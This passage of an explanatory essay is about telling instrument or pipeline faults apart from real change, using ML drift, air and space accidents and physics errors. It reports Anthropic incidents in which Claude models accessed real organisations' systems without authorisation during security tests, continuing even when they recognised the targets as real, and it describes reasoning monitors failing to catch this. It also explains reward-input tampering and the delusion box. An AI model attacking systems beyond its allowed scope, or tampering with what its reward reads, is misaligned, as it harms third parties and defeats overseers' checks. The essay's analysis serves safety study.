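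Leaving noisy records unadjusted is also risky. Even in Germany, where breaks are comparatively small and infrequent, Venema estimates that they typically cause an error of 0.4 °C per century in the trend at a single station.

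## Data pipelines in production

Unlike a climatologist with old thermometer readings, an engineer who has kept last year's raw data can run it through this year's software. Engineers can also make the input pipeline log each step. Even so, faults can go unnoticed for months, because a faulty pipeline usually keeps producing plausible numbers.

### How inputs change without notice

Suppose a music streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will cancel. Its pipeline turns raw records, such as a log of every song played, into features, the numbers the model receives. Different teams often run the log, the pipeline and the model. According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), the owners of source data frequently rename or drop columns or change their data types without notice. They may also keep a column's name but change how they fill it in.

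If someone renames the field that counts plays, the pipeline may treat the count as missing and fill in a default of zero. The model then receives data in which every subscriber seems to have stopped listening. If listening time starts to arrive in hours instead of minutes, no values are missing, but someone who listens for 30 minutes a day appears to listen for half a minute.

A feature can also be computed differently in training and live use, a fault engineers call training-serving skew. Often one program computes the feature from stored history for training and another computes it for live requests. Suppose the first divides a week's 21 plays by seven days and the second mistakenly divides them by 30. The model was trained on a value of 3 but now receives 0.7. If the bug has been there since launch, comparing this week's live data with last week's won't reveal it.

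Many models retrain on new data every few hours or days, so they can learn faults in that data. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), a study at Meta, gives the example of a Facebook app release in which the audio does not work. A model retrained on the resulting data can still pass its final check, because the held-back data used for that check probably contain the same fault. When engineers repair the audio, the model's performance suffers again because it has adapted to the broken version.

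The most confusing faults look like a real change in behaviour. The streaming service's pipeline matches accounts to the listening log by an identifier (a join) and enters zero plays when it finds no match. Suppose 10 per cent of subscribers normally play nothing in a week, and 40 per cent of these cancel, compared with 5 per cent of the others, so 8.5 per cent cancel overall. One week, 55 per cent of the records show no plays.

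If those subscribers really have stopped listening, and cancel at the same rate as earlier inactive ones, about 24 per cent of all subscribers will cancel. If the join has instead failed for a random half of the records, the share with no plays also rises to 55 per cent (10 plus half of 90), but cancellations stay at 8.5 per cent. The play counts fit both explanations, but the pipeline can record whether each match succeeded, and a jump in failed matches would point to the join.

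*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when engineers assume the wrong cause. The researchers used real subscriber data and simulated a drop in activity and a failed join. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using the new outcomes. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

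| What had changed | Assuming no change | Assuming subscribers changed | Assuming recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was correct, but when the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than if the engineers had assumed that nothing had changed.

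### The replay test

In a replay test, an engineer runs the same stored raw input through the old and new versions of the pipeline. The world and the sensors affect both runs only through that input, so any difference in what the model receives must come from the software.

Suppose the room also warmed from 20 to 23 °C on the day the building's software switched from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The model's input would have fallen from 68 to 23. If the engineer has stored the thermometer's raw signal, replaying the readings from before and after the change through both versions of the software gives four numbers. The old version gives 68 and 73.4, and the new version gives 20 and 23.

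| Stored raw signal | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday, room at 20 °C | 68 | 20 |
| Today, room at 23 °C | 73.4 | 23 |

Each row shows the effect of the software on a fixed signal, and each column shows the effect of the warmer room with fixed software. On yesterday's signal, the new software lowers the input by 48. With the new software, the warming then raises it by 3, for a total fall of 45. No such table is possible for thermometer A's offset, because nobody can use the thermometer to measure yesterday's room again.

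The engineer should first run the old software twice on the same input. If the two results differ, perhaps because the program uses random numbers or today's date, a difference between the old and new versions doesn't show that the new version caused it. Both versions also need the same settings and lookup tables, unless the engineer wants to test a change in those.

A replay misses every change that happened before the inputs were stored. If thermometer A develops a three-degree offset, the error is already in *r*, and both versions pass it on. The broken audio in the Facebook example would also affect the raw logs, so the old and new software would produce the same results from them.

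A replay can also miss a fault that has since gone away. Suppose a nightly job fails because a table arrives late. By morning the table is there, and both versions compute the correct features. The engineer can find this fault by comparing the rerun with the features the model received, if someone saved them. Running the training code on the raw inputs of live requests exposes training-serving skew in the same way.

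### Everyday checks

Most teams rely on simpler checks that run all the time. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that input errors can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm, and that companies should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm. Their system at Google, as Shankar and colleagues describe it, checks each record against a schema that lists expected types and loose limits, such as that an age cannot be negative. The system can also measure how far a feature's distribution has moved.

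A schema check can catch a missing play count, but it will accept 30 seconds of listening as valid even if the true figure was different. Shankar and colleagues call such checks necessary but not sufficient, since most pipelines have them and still suffer many corruptions. They also report that alarms based on large differences in distribution produced too many false positives at both Google and Meta.

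Version logs record when code and settings changed, and lineage records which tables and steps produced each feature. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues asked 37 practitioners, in seven focus groups at six organisations, how they use such information. Only two groups had lineage graphs. One of these teams used its graph to find a filter that had shrunk its sample. A team without a graph spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting where source data entered the system. That team kept version logs, but nobody had linked them to the alarms.

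At another company, a faulty filter removed a quarter of the data for what an engineer thought was a few months before anyone noticed.

When one team's predictions shifted in every customer group, the team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, and the cause was indeed an upstream outage. Alippi and colleagues' sensor network used the opposite rule, treating a change that affected all its sensors as a change in the environment. Each rule depends on what the sources share. Sensors on one mountain share the weather, while customers in different countries may share little except the company's software. The company's rule would fail in a pandemic, which would affect every customer group, just as the sensor network's rule failed when the gateway in the Alps did.

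### What drift alarms turn out to be

In six of the seven focus groups, practitioners described data faults as the main kind of failure inside their systems, but this does not show what share of drift alarms come from such faults. The survey *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) also lists drift, poor data and unforeseen cases as causes of the most frequent problems, but it relies on practitioners' own accounts.

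To measure the share, researchers would have to trace each alarm in a series to its cause. None of these studies did so, and published figures seem to be scarce or missing. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) still lists separating genuine shifts from seasonal patterns, batch effects and noise as one of the field's gaps.

The study at Meta compared alarms with a record of bad days. Engineers there had first set an alarm for when the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30 per cent, but it produced so many false positives that they silenced it and eventually abandoned the method. Shankar and colleagues then developed a system that groups related features and compares each day with many earlier days, so that it does not mistake an ordinary weekend for a fault.

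They tested it on two Instagram data sets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 features. On average, the share of alarms that were correct was 2.1 times as high as with an earlier method. It was 2.9 times as high on the first data set and 1.3 times as high on the second. Failures were more common in the second data set, making up 44 to 59 per cent of days, compared with 17 to 33 per cent in the first, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count.

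But a "failure" was a day on which the model's errors rose, its probabilities were badly off or users clicked much less than usual. An engineer confirmed that these were real performance problems that needed fixing, but that doesn't establish that a pipeline fault caused each one, since clicks could also fall because users suddenly lost interest. The results therefore show that the system predicts these problems better, but not that it can distinguish a broken pipeline from a change in users' behaviour.

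Some alarms happen purely by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring, drawing every day's records from the same unchanged data. A widely used measure, the population stability index, sorts each feature's values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the share in older data. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on an average of 1.6 days when each had 200.

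This is roughly what one would expect. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone gives an average index of about 9/50 = 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, and Singh's data had 14 features that could cross it. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold for other tests greatly reduced false alarms, but this finding is doubtful because the paper's detailed results are identical with and without the stricter threshold.

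Shankar and Parameswaran (2022) point out in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* that a statistical test on a very large data set can report a highly significant difference that has no practical importance. A team at a large company that runs such a test on thousands of features will receive more alarms than it can investigate.

Company reports are good evidence that these faults happen and that engineers ignore alarms that are usually wrong, but poor evidence of how common the faults are elsewhere. Meta withheld details of its features for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and the researchers were evaluating their own system. All such reports also omit faults that nobody noticed. The focus groups covered more companies, but the researchers who ran them did not check participants' accounts against alarm settings or incident records.

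### Recording the environment and the system separately

An alarm is easier to interpret if someone has recorded what was happening outside the data. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies and proposes organising this information under two headings. The natural environment includes customers, competitors, seasons and planned events. The technical system includes source tables, processing steps, models and the decisions that depend on them.

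One example is a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have drawn younger users away, in which case the model may need retraining. Or a changed schema and outdated features may have corrupted the data, in which case the pipeline needs repair. The engineers cannot identify the cause from visit counts alone, but they might be able to with a campaign calendar, news of competitors and the pipeline's error logs.

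Leest and colleagues used focus groups to test whether this scheme describes what practitioners record. Most of what the practitioners mentioned fitted, but the researchers added categories for business outcomes and for the features a model receives at prediction time. They also found that teams recorded much less about the environment than about their own systems, and often asked analysts to explain a shift. The focus groups did not test whether recording both leads to more correct diagnoses.

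*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) turned the scheme into a procedure. An engineer uses causal attribution to trace a shift back through the pipeline, and looks for a cause in the environment only if the shift is already present in the pipeline's first input. Even then, the cause may still be internal or external, for the same reason that a replay cannot test what happened before *r*. If no known outside event explains the shift, the result is "cannot determine".

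*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), another review, presents these maps as a way to distinguish internal faults from outside changes and avoid needless retraining. But the paper that proposed them illustrates the procedure with invented scenarios and calls for experiments and case studies.

The 2026 study of the streaming service provides a partial test. Leest and colleagues took old records with known outcomes, reproduced the pipeline faults on them, and reweighted them to resemble the current population, using only data that the faults had not affected. On twelve public data sets with simulated missing values, this combined method estimated the F1 score with an average error of 0.026, compared with 0.040 when they attributed the whole shift to the population and 0.048 when they assumed no change. On loan data with missing values, however, assuming no change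 gave a slightly better F1 estimate than the combined method.

The researchers told the method which faults were present in these experiments, so the results show the value of knowing the cause but do not test a way to find it. They also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring with five faults, this time using the pipeline's records to flag what had changed. In week 6, a join failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped the model little. Correcting a changed payment code would have helped more. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The simulated faults had not caused the fall, and the method missed it.

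## Accidents and errors in which instrument and world were confused

An engineer who suspects a fault in a data pipeline can usually stop, check the logs and rerun the old software. Pilots and spacecraft have to act on their readings within seconds or minutes. Scientists have more time, but they may have no second instrument to consult.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after it took off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The fault began in a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Software called MCAS was supposed to push the nose down when the angle became too large.

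The aircraft had two of these sensors, one of which gave the correct angle throughout. MCAS used only one at a time, and the one it was using read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down although the wings were working normally. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that relying on one sensor had made MCAS vulnerable. Boeing had also assumed, following official guidance, that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and the investigators found that the pilots did not understand what was happening.

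According to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the investigation, the previous crew had similar problems after mechanics installed the faulty sensor. That crew's defect report was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault before the next flight. In March 2019, one angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. The false reading set off MCAS, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

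Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to compare the two sensors. As with thermometers A and B, a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Detecting the disagreement is enough here, because MCAS can safely stay off while the pilots fly the aircraft without it.

### A Mars lander below ground

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander had to land with whatever information it had. The agency's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), describes how the lander came to calculate that it was underground while it was still 3.7 km above Mars.

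When the parachute opened on 19 October 2016, the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure. They correctly raised a flag to show that they had saturated, or reached their limit. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was really swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees and showed the lander nearly upside down.

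The designers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about a second. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only two or three degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded. The channel change was in the software that processed the gyroscopes' readings, and the gyroscopes had not failed.

The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert distance into altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical:

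*altitude = distance × cos(angle)*.

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became an altitude of about −3.6 km.

The lander checked the radar against the gyroscopes, and the check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only that the radar might be wrong. Since the lander could not land without the radar, the software used it anyway, still combined with the false orientation. It released the parachute and, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports, fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of the planned 30. The lander fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

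Tolker-Nielsen lists several simple checks that could have exposed the error. An altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had been pointing at the sky. The inquiry board thought the lander might have worked out its orientation from the radar and still landed safely.

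The simulations also contained a model error, because they left out how a parachute's open area pulsates at supersonic speed. The board thought this pulsation alone could explain the violent swinging. NASA's experience and wind-tunnel tests suggested that such motion was to be expected.

### Three speed probes and one cloud

Air France flight 447 had more redundancy than either of these. The Airbus A330 carried three airspeed probes, each with its own computer and heating control. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked all three within seconds of one another. The aircraft crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

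Each probe faces forward and measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with speed. Ice inside the tube lowers the measured pressure, so the computed speed drops. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigators, the flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, they reject both.

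Comparing the airspeed probes protects the aircraft when one fails, but if two ice up in the same way, the computers can reject the good one. BEA studied 13 other incidents in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. In two of them, the crew switched the autopilot back on while two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose each of *n* probes fails with probability *p* on a given flight, and a fraction *β* of those failures come from something that disables every probe at once. The probability that all of them fail is then roughly

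*βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ*.

If each probe fails on one flight in a thousand and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. If 5 per cent of the failures have a shared cause, all three fail together on about one flight in 20,000. Adding a fourth identical probe barely changes this, because the shared cause would disable it too. All three probes on flight 447 were blocked, and recovery from arbitrary faults is impossible in general once half the sensors have failed.

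A different kind of instrument helps more. In an example from the BEA report, ice in the probes reduces an A330's computed airspeed from 461 to 182 knots. The inertial system, which measures motion without the probes, still gives a ground speed of 431 knots. The aircraft's computers calculate the wind from the difference between the two speeds, so a 30-knot headwind appears to become a 249-knot tailwind. The wind could hardly change that much within seconds, so the result indicates a fault even if all three probes agree.

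On flight 447, the probes iced up at slightly different times, so the computers detected the inconsistency and disconnected the autopilot. The crew received no message that the measured speeds disagreed. The pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings but did not begin the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which they would have set a known pitch and engine thrust. BEA's simulation suggests that the pitch and altitude would have changed little if the pilot had left the controls alone. Instead, he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled.

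By then the probes were no longer the main problem. The left-hand display showed a wrong speed for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The stall warning was accurate and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. Another alarm had been sounding for much of the time, and brief stall warnings earlier may have made this one less credible. Many crews in similar incidents had also doubted the warning.

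The software added to the confusion. It rejects the angle-of-attack readings when all the measured speeds fall below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. Without those readings, the stall warning stops. This rule prevents false alarms, but here it silenced the warning while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning and made the stall worse.

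Air France had begun replacing this model of probe two days before the crash. A better probe is less likely to ice up, but three probes of the same model still share any remaining weaknesses.

### Low ozone over Antarctica

People tend to describe the opposite mistake when they tell the story of the Antarctic ozone hole. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), a letter in a statistics bulletin, repeats the usual version. In that version, NASA's satellite recorded the hole, but its software suppressed the unusually low values, and NASA found them only after other scientists had published the discovery.

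The NASA scientists remember it differently. RealClimate (2017), citing statements by Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, reports that the software flagged low values as suspect but that people did look at the flags. The team began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984 and noticed a large increase in flagged readings.

The NASA team first suspected the sensor, as scientists usually do, and looked for ground measurements. The only current public data from Antarctica came from the South Pole, where ozone was measured at about 300 Dobson units, the usual measure of the total amount overhead. This cast doubt on the much lower satellite values. British scientists had other Antarctic readings, but the NASA team had no access to them.

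The satellite's readings were normal outside the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the Antarctic air in winter and spring. A general fault in the instrument should have affected other regions too. The normal readings were therefore good evidence of a real change, though not proof, since some faults appear only under unusual conditions. The low values were real, so the South Pole figure that was supposed to settle the question must have been either wrong or unrepresentative.

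Joseph Farman and colleagues announced the loss of ozone in May 1985, using British ground readings. That August, Bhartia showed a satellite image of the whole hole at a meeting in Prague, according to Gizmodo's *Our first view of the depleting ozone layer*. The flags therefore contributed to a delay, but the software did not hide the hole from the scientists. NASA had kept the flagged readings, so the team could go back to them. Bhartia (2018) counted the discovery among the surprises that happen more often than statistical theory predicts. A limit based on past readings is least reliable for such events.

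### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Physicists on the OPERA experiment suspected a fault from the start. They timed neutrinos, which pass through rock almost unhindered, over the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In September 2011 they reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. They had spent months looking for an error, and they published the result so that others could look too.

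Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 were already evidence against OPERA's result. They had reached Earth within hours of its light after travelling for some 168,000 years. If they had outpaced light by the fraction OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years early. This evidence was not conclusive, because the supernova's neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's.

The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and again found a lead of about 60 nanoseconds. This ruled out a mistake about when each neutrino had left within a long pulse. But the new measurement used the same timing equipment, so it repeated any error in that equipment, just as thermometer A repeats its offset however often one reads it.

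Early in 2012, the OPERA team found two faults. A badly connected optical cable delayed the time signal to the detector by about 73 nanoseconds, which made neutrinos seem early. A clock that ran slightly fast made them seem late by about 15 nanoseconds. The net effect accounts for nearly all of the apparent 60-nanosecond lead over light. Records of cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector showed a timing shift of about the same size as the cable delay, starting in 2008. ICARUS, another detector in the laboratory, timed neutrinos from CERN and measured no lead over light. OPERA's corrected result also agreed with the speed of light.

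### Real systems taken for a simulation

Sometimes all the readings are accurate, but the observer is wrong about what is producing them. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

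In the incident that Anthropic found most worrying, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet in its written reasoning as simulated. Researchers later showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly identified about 1 per cent as real, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

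The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. It also had a reason for initial scepticism, since it had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But enough evidence should change an initial belief. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new clue is twice as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulation. Ten independent clues make the odds about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real system.

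The model's reasoning instead attributed the clues to a very elaborate simulation. A perfect copy of the internet would produce every one of them, so no amount of evidence from the outputs alone could refute that explanation. But continuing against a real system by mistake harms other people, which is worse than wasting a test by stopping a simulated exercise.

An unreleased research model investigated whether its internet was real and found mixed signs. It treated 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to a real system and concluded that it was in a replica. A separate copy of the model, judging each piece of evidence alone, put the share at 66 per cent. Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when researchers replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

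It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 really mistook real targets for simulated ones. When Anthropic first described three of the incidents, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it accepted the models' claims that they believed their targets were simulated. The September assessment withdraws that explanation as too strong. When researchers edited the record at one point to make the internet look more clearly real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still went ahead about as often, in roughly 45 per cent of replays. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from continuing by the same route.

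In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, so a better diagnosis would not have prevented that attack.

Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. This is another common-cause failure, since a monitor that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's error. Monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

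### Comparing the cases

| Case | Independent channels | Shared cause of failure | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Two angle sensors, of which MCAS used one | None; the second sensor worked | 13 minutes, though the design assumed a response in 3 seconds |
| Schiaparelli | Gyroscopes and radar | The altitude calculation combined the radar with the false orientation | About 30 seconds from switching on the radar to releasing the parachute |
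| Air France 447 | Three speed probes, plus inertial and angle sensors | Ice crystals blocked all three probes | About 45 seconds before the lasting stall warning |
| Ozone hole | Satellite and separate ground stations | None known | Months |
| OPERA | One timing system at first, later other detectors | Every measurement used the same cable and clock | Months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Many outputs from outside systems | One false premise affected how the model interpreted them all | Many hours |

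Having more channels did not reliably lead to better outcomes in these cases. Lion Air's system did not use the correct reading from its second sensor, and Schiaparelli's combined a correct radar reading with a bad one. More time helped the scientists because they used it to obtain measurements that did not share the suspected fault. Mythos 5 had hours but never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

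Confusion about an instrument was only part of what went wrong. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. BEA's account of flight 447 describes both the iced probes and the crew's actions, and its investigations do not assign blame. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France solely culpable and convicted them of involuntary manslaughter, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The ruling overturned a 2023 acquittal, and Airbus (2026) has said it will appeal.

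Accident reports do not give error rates, because investigators select the cases that went badly. The same error can end safely, as it did in the 13 incidents that BEA compared with flight 447. None of those crews followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed either, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits and every crew got its autopilot back. The 13 are not a complete count, because BEA found that crews often report such events too vaguely for anyone to analyse. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as the four, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many times a model reached a real system, recognised it and stopped.

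## Why an agent rewarded for what its sensors show may alter them

Unlike anyone aboard flight 447 or at OPERA, the bettor in Paris stood to gain from a false reading. A machine can be in the same position. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions earn more of it. Suppose we reward an agent for every hour in which thermometer A reads 20 °C. The agent can earn this reward by heating the room or by heating only the thermometer, which takes far less energy.

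Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for "reward function". A plainer name is reward-input tampering. The agent alters the information its reward function receives, so its reward no longer reflects how well it does the task. Another of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

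### Two routes to the same reward

Until now, the channel's condition *c* has changed by accident or because someone else interfered. Here the agent's own action *a* can change it as well:

*s′ = f(s, a)*, *c′ = h(c, a)*, *o′ = g(s′; c′)* and *r = R(o′)*.

The function *h* describes how actions affect the channel, and *R* is the reward function. If the room is at 17 °C and thermometer A is accurate, it reads 17. The agent can raise either *s* or *c* by three degrees. Either way the thermometer reads 20, and the reward is the same because *R* depends only on the reading.

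Everitt and colleagues draw such situations as causal influence diagrams. A square is a decision by the agent, a diamond is a reward, and a circle is anything else that can vary. A solid arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second, while a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. To find out what an agent might gain by influencing, we follow the arrows from a square to a diamond and list everything on the way. Here there are two paths:

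*a → s′ → o′ → r* and *a → c′ → o′ → r*.

The designers wanted the agent to use the first path, but the second also ends at the reward. If no path ran through *c′*, the agent could not gain anything by changing it. But a path through *c′* does not guarantee a gain, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. For example, an agent might be able to cool the thermometer but not warm it, and then interfering would gain it nothing. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent *may* have an incentive to tamper.

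Altering a sensor and rewriting the reward function are related problems that need different remedies. An agent might rewrite its reward function so that it rewards any reading. One remedy is to have the agent judge every future outcome by its current reward function, under which the rewrite has no benefit. This does not stop the agent from heating the thermometer, because the current reward function rewards a reading of 20 however it is produced.

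The other problem is a badly chosen reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon learns to turn in circles. Its sensors report its movements correctly, so the mistake is in the designers' choice of reward.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate tampering. An agent in the grid can push a diamond or a rock from square to square, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area.

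Two special squares alter what the agent sees. Each time the agent steps on the first, a fake diamond appears in one of the four squares in its view. The second adds fake rocks in the same way. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

The grid contains one real diamond. The agent can push it into the goal area in two steps and then earn a reward of 1 per step, or it can fill its view with four fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and earn up to 4 per step. Suppose the second plan takes ten steps to prepare. Over *T* steps, the first plan earns *T* − 2 and the second earns 4(*T* − 10), so tampering earns more reward once *T* is at least 13. In a shorter episode, an agent that maximises its reward would push the real diamond.

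### Where tampering begins

Almost everything an agent does changes what its sensors show. If a robot turns its head, its camera shows a different part of the room, but that isn't tampering. Designers expect the relation between the observations and the things that matter for the task to vary somewhat. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering as pushing this relation outside its "intended range of variation".

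The relation between the task and what the reward function receives is, loosely, how changing something relevant to the task would affect what the reward function receives. If someone adds a real diamond to the goal area, a robot that has turned its head away will see it when it looks back, but a robot with a picture of the goal area taped over its lens will not see it from any angle.

The definition has to refer to the things that matter for the task, not the whole state of the world. A camera with a picture taped over it still shows what is in front of it, just as the thermometer in Paris may have correctly measured heated air. If the task were to put up pictures where the camera could see them, taping one over the camera would be a legitimate way to do it.

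An engineer therefore cannot identify tampering from changes in *c* alone, because someone has to specify which values of *c* are acceptable. This is easy for a thermometer, whose offset should be near zero, but harder for a household robot that has good reasons to move its camera, wipe the lens and switch on lights.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau had described the problem more generally in 2011. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. If the environment sends *oᵉ*, the agent receives *o = d(oᵉ)*, and it can choose the function *d* as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

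They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which differ only in what they seek.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The highest total reward | Sets the reward it receives to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Produces those observations directly |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is trivial to predict |
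| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out theories about its environment | Avoids constant use, because it learns nothing from its own output |

The argument for the reward-seeking agent is short. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least *P*. If it doesn't, it can expect at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

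*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from doing the task will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91 per cent sure. Doing well at the task only delays when the agent uses the box, because exploration can make it as sure as it likes that the box exists.

### Utility over an inferred state

All the agents that misused the box valued something computed from their observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed valuing the state of the world instead, as the agent infers it. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates the utility of a history *h*, which is everything it has done and observed, as

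*u(h)* = Σ over *z* of *P(z | h) · u(h, z)*,

where *z* runs over the possible histories of the world's hidden states. Hibbard compares this with caring about one's dogs while they are out of sight. Someone who wants them to be well relies on a belief about how they are, and a film of happy dogs would not change that belief.

One of Hibbard's examples amounts to a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position, and it can also overwrite what it sees. If it does not overwrite its view, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves its sensor alone. If the utility depended on the displayed position instead, the agent could display whatever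 it predicted and score 1 every time.

An agent gains nothing by faking a reading if its reward depends on what it believes about the world. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the room is at 20 °C, and its reward equals that probability. If it heats the thermometer, it knows that the new reading is no evidence about the room's temperature, so its reward stays at 0.6. If it reads an accurate thermometer instead, the probability goes to 1 six times in ten and to 0 the other four times, so its average reward is still 0.6. Reading the thermometer increases the average reward only if the agent can use what it learns, for example by turning on the heater when it finds the room cold.

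Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs its sensors, so it has no particular reason to keep them accurate.

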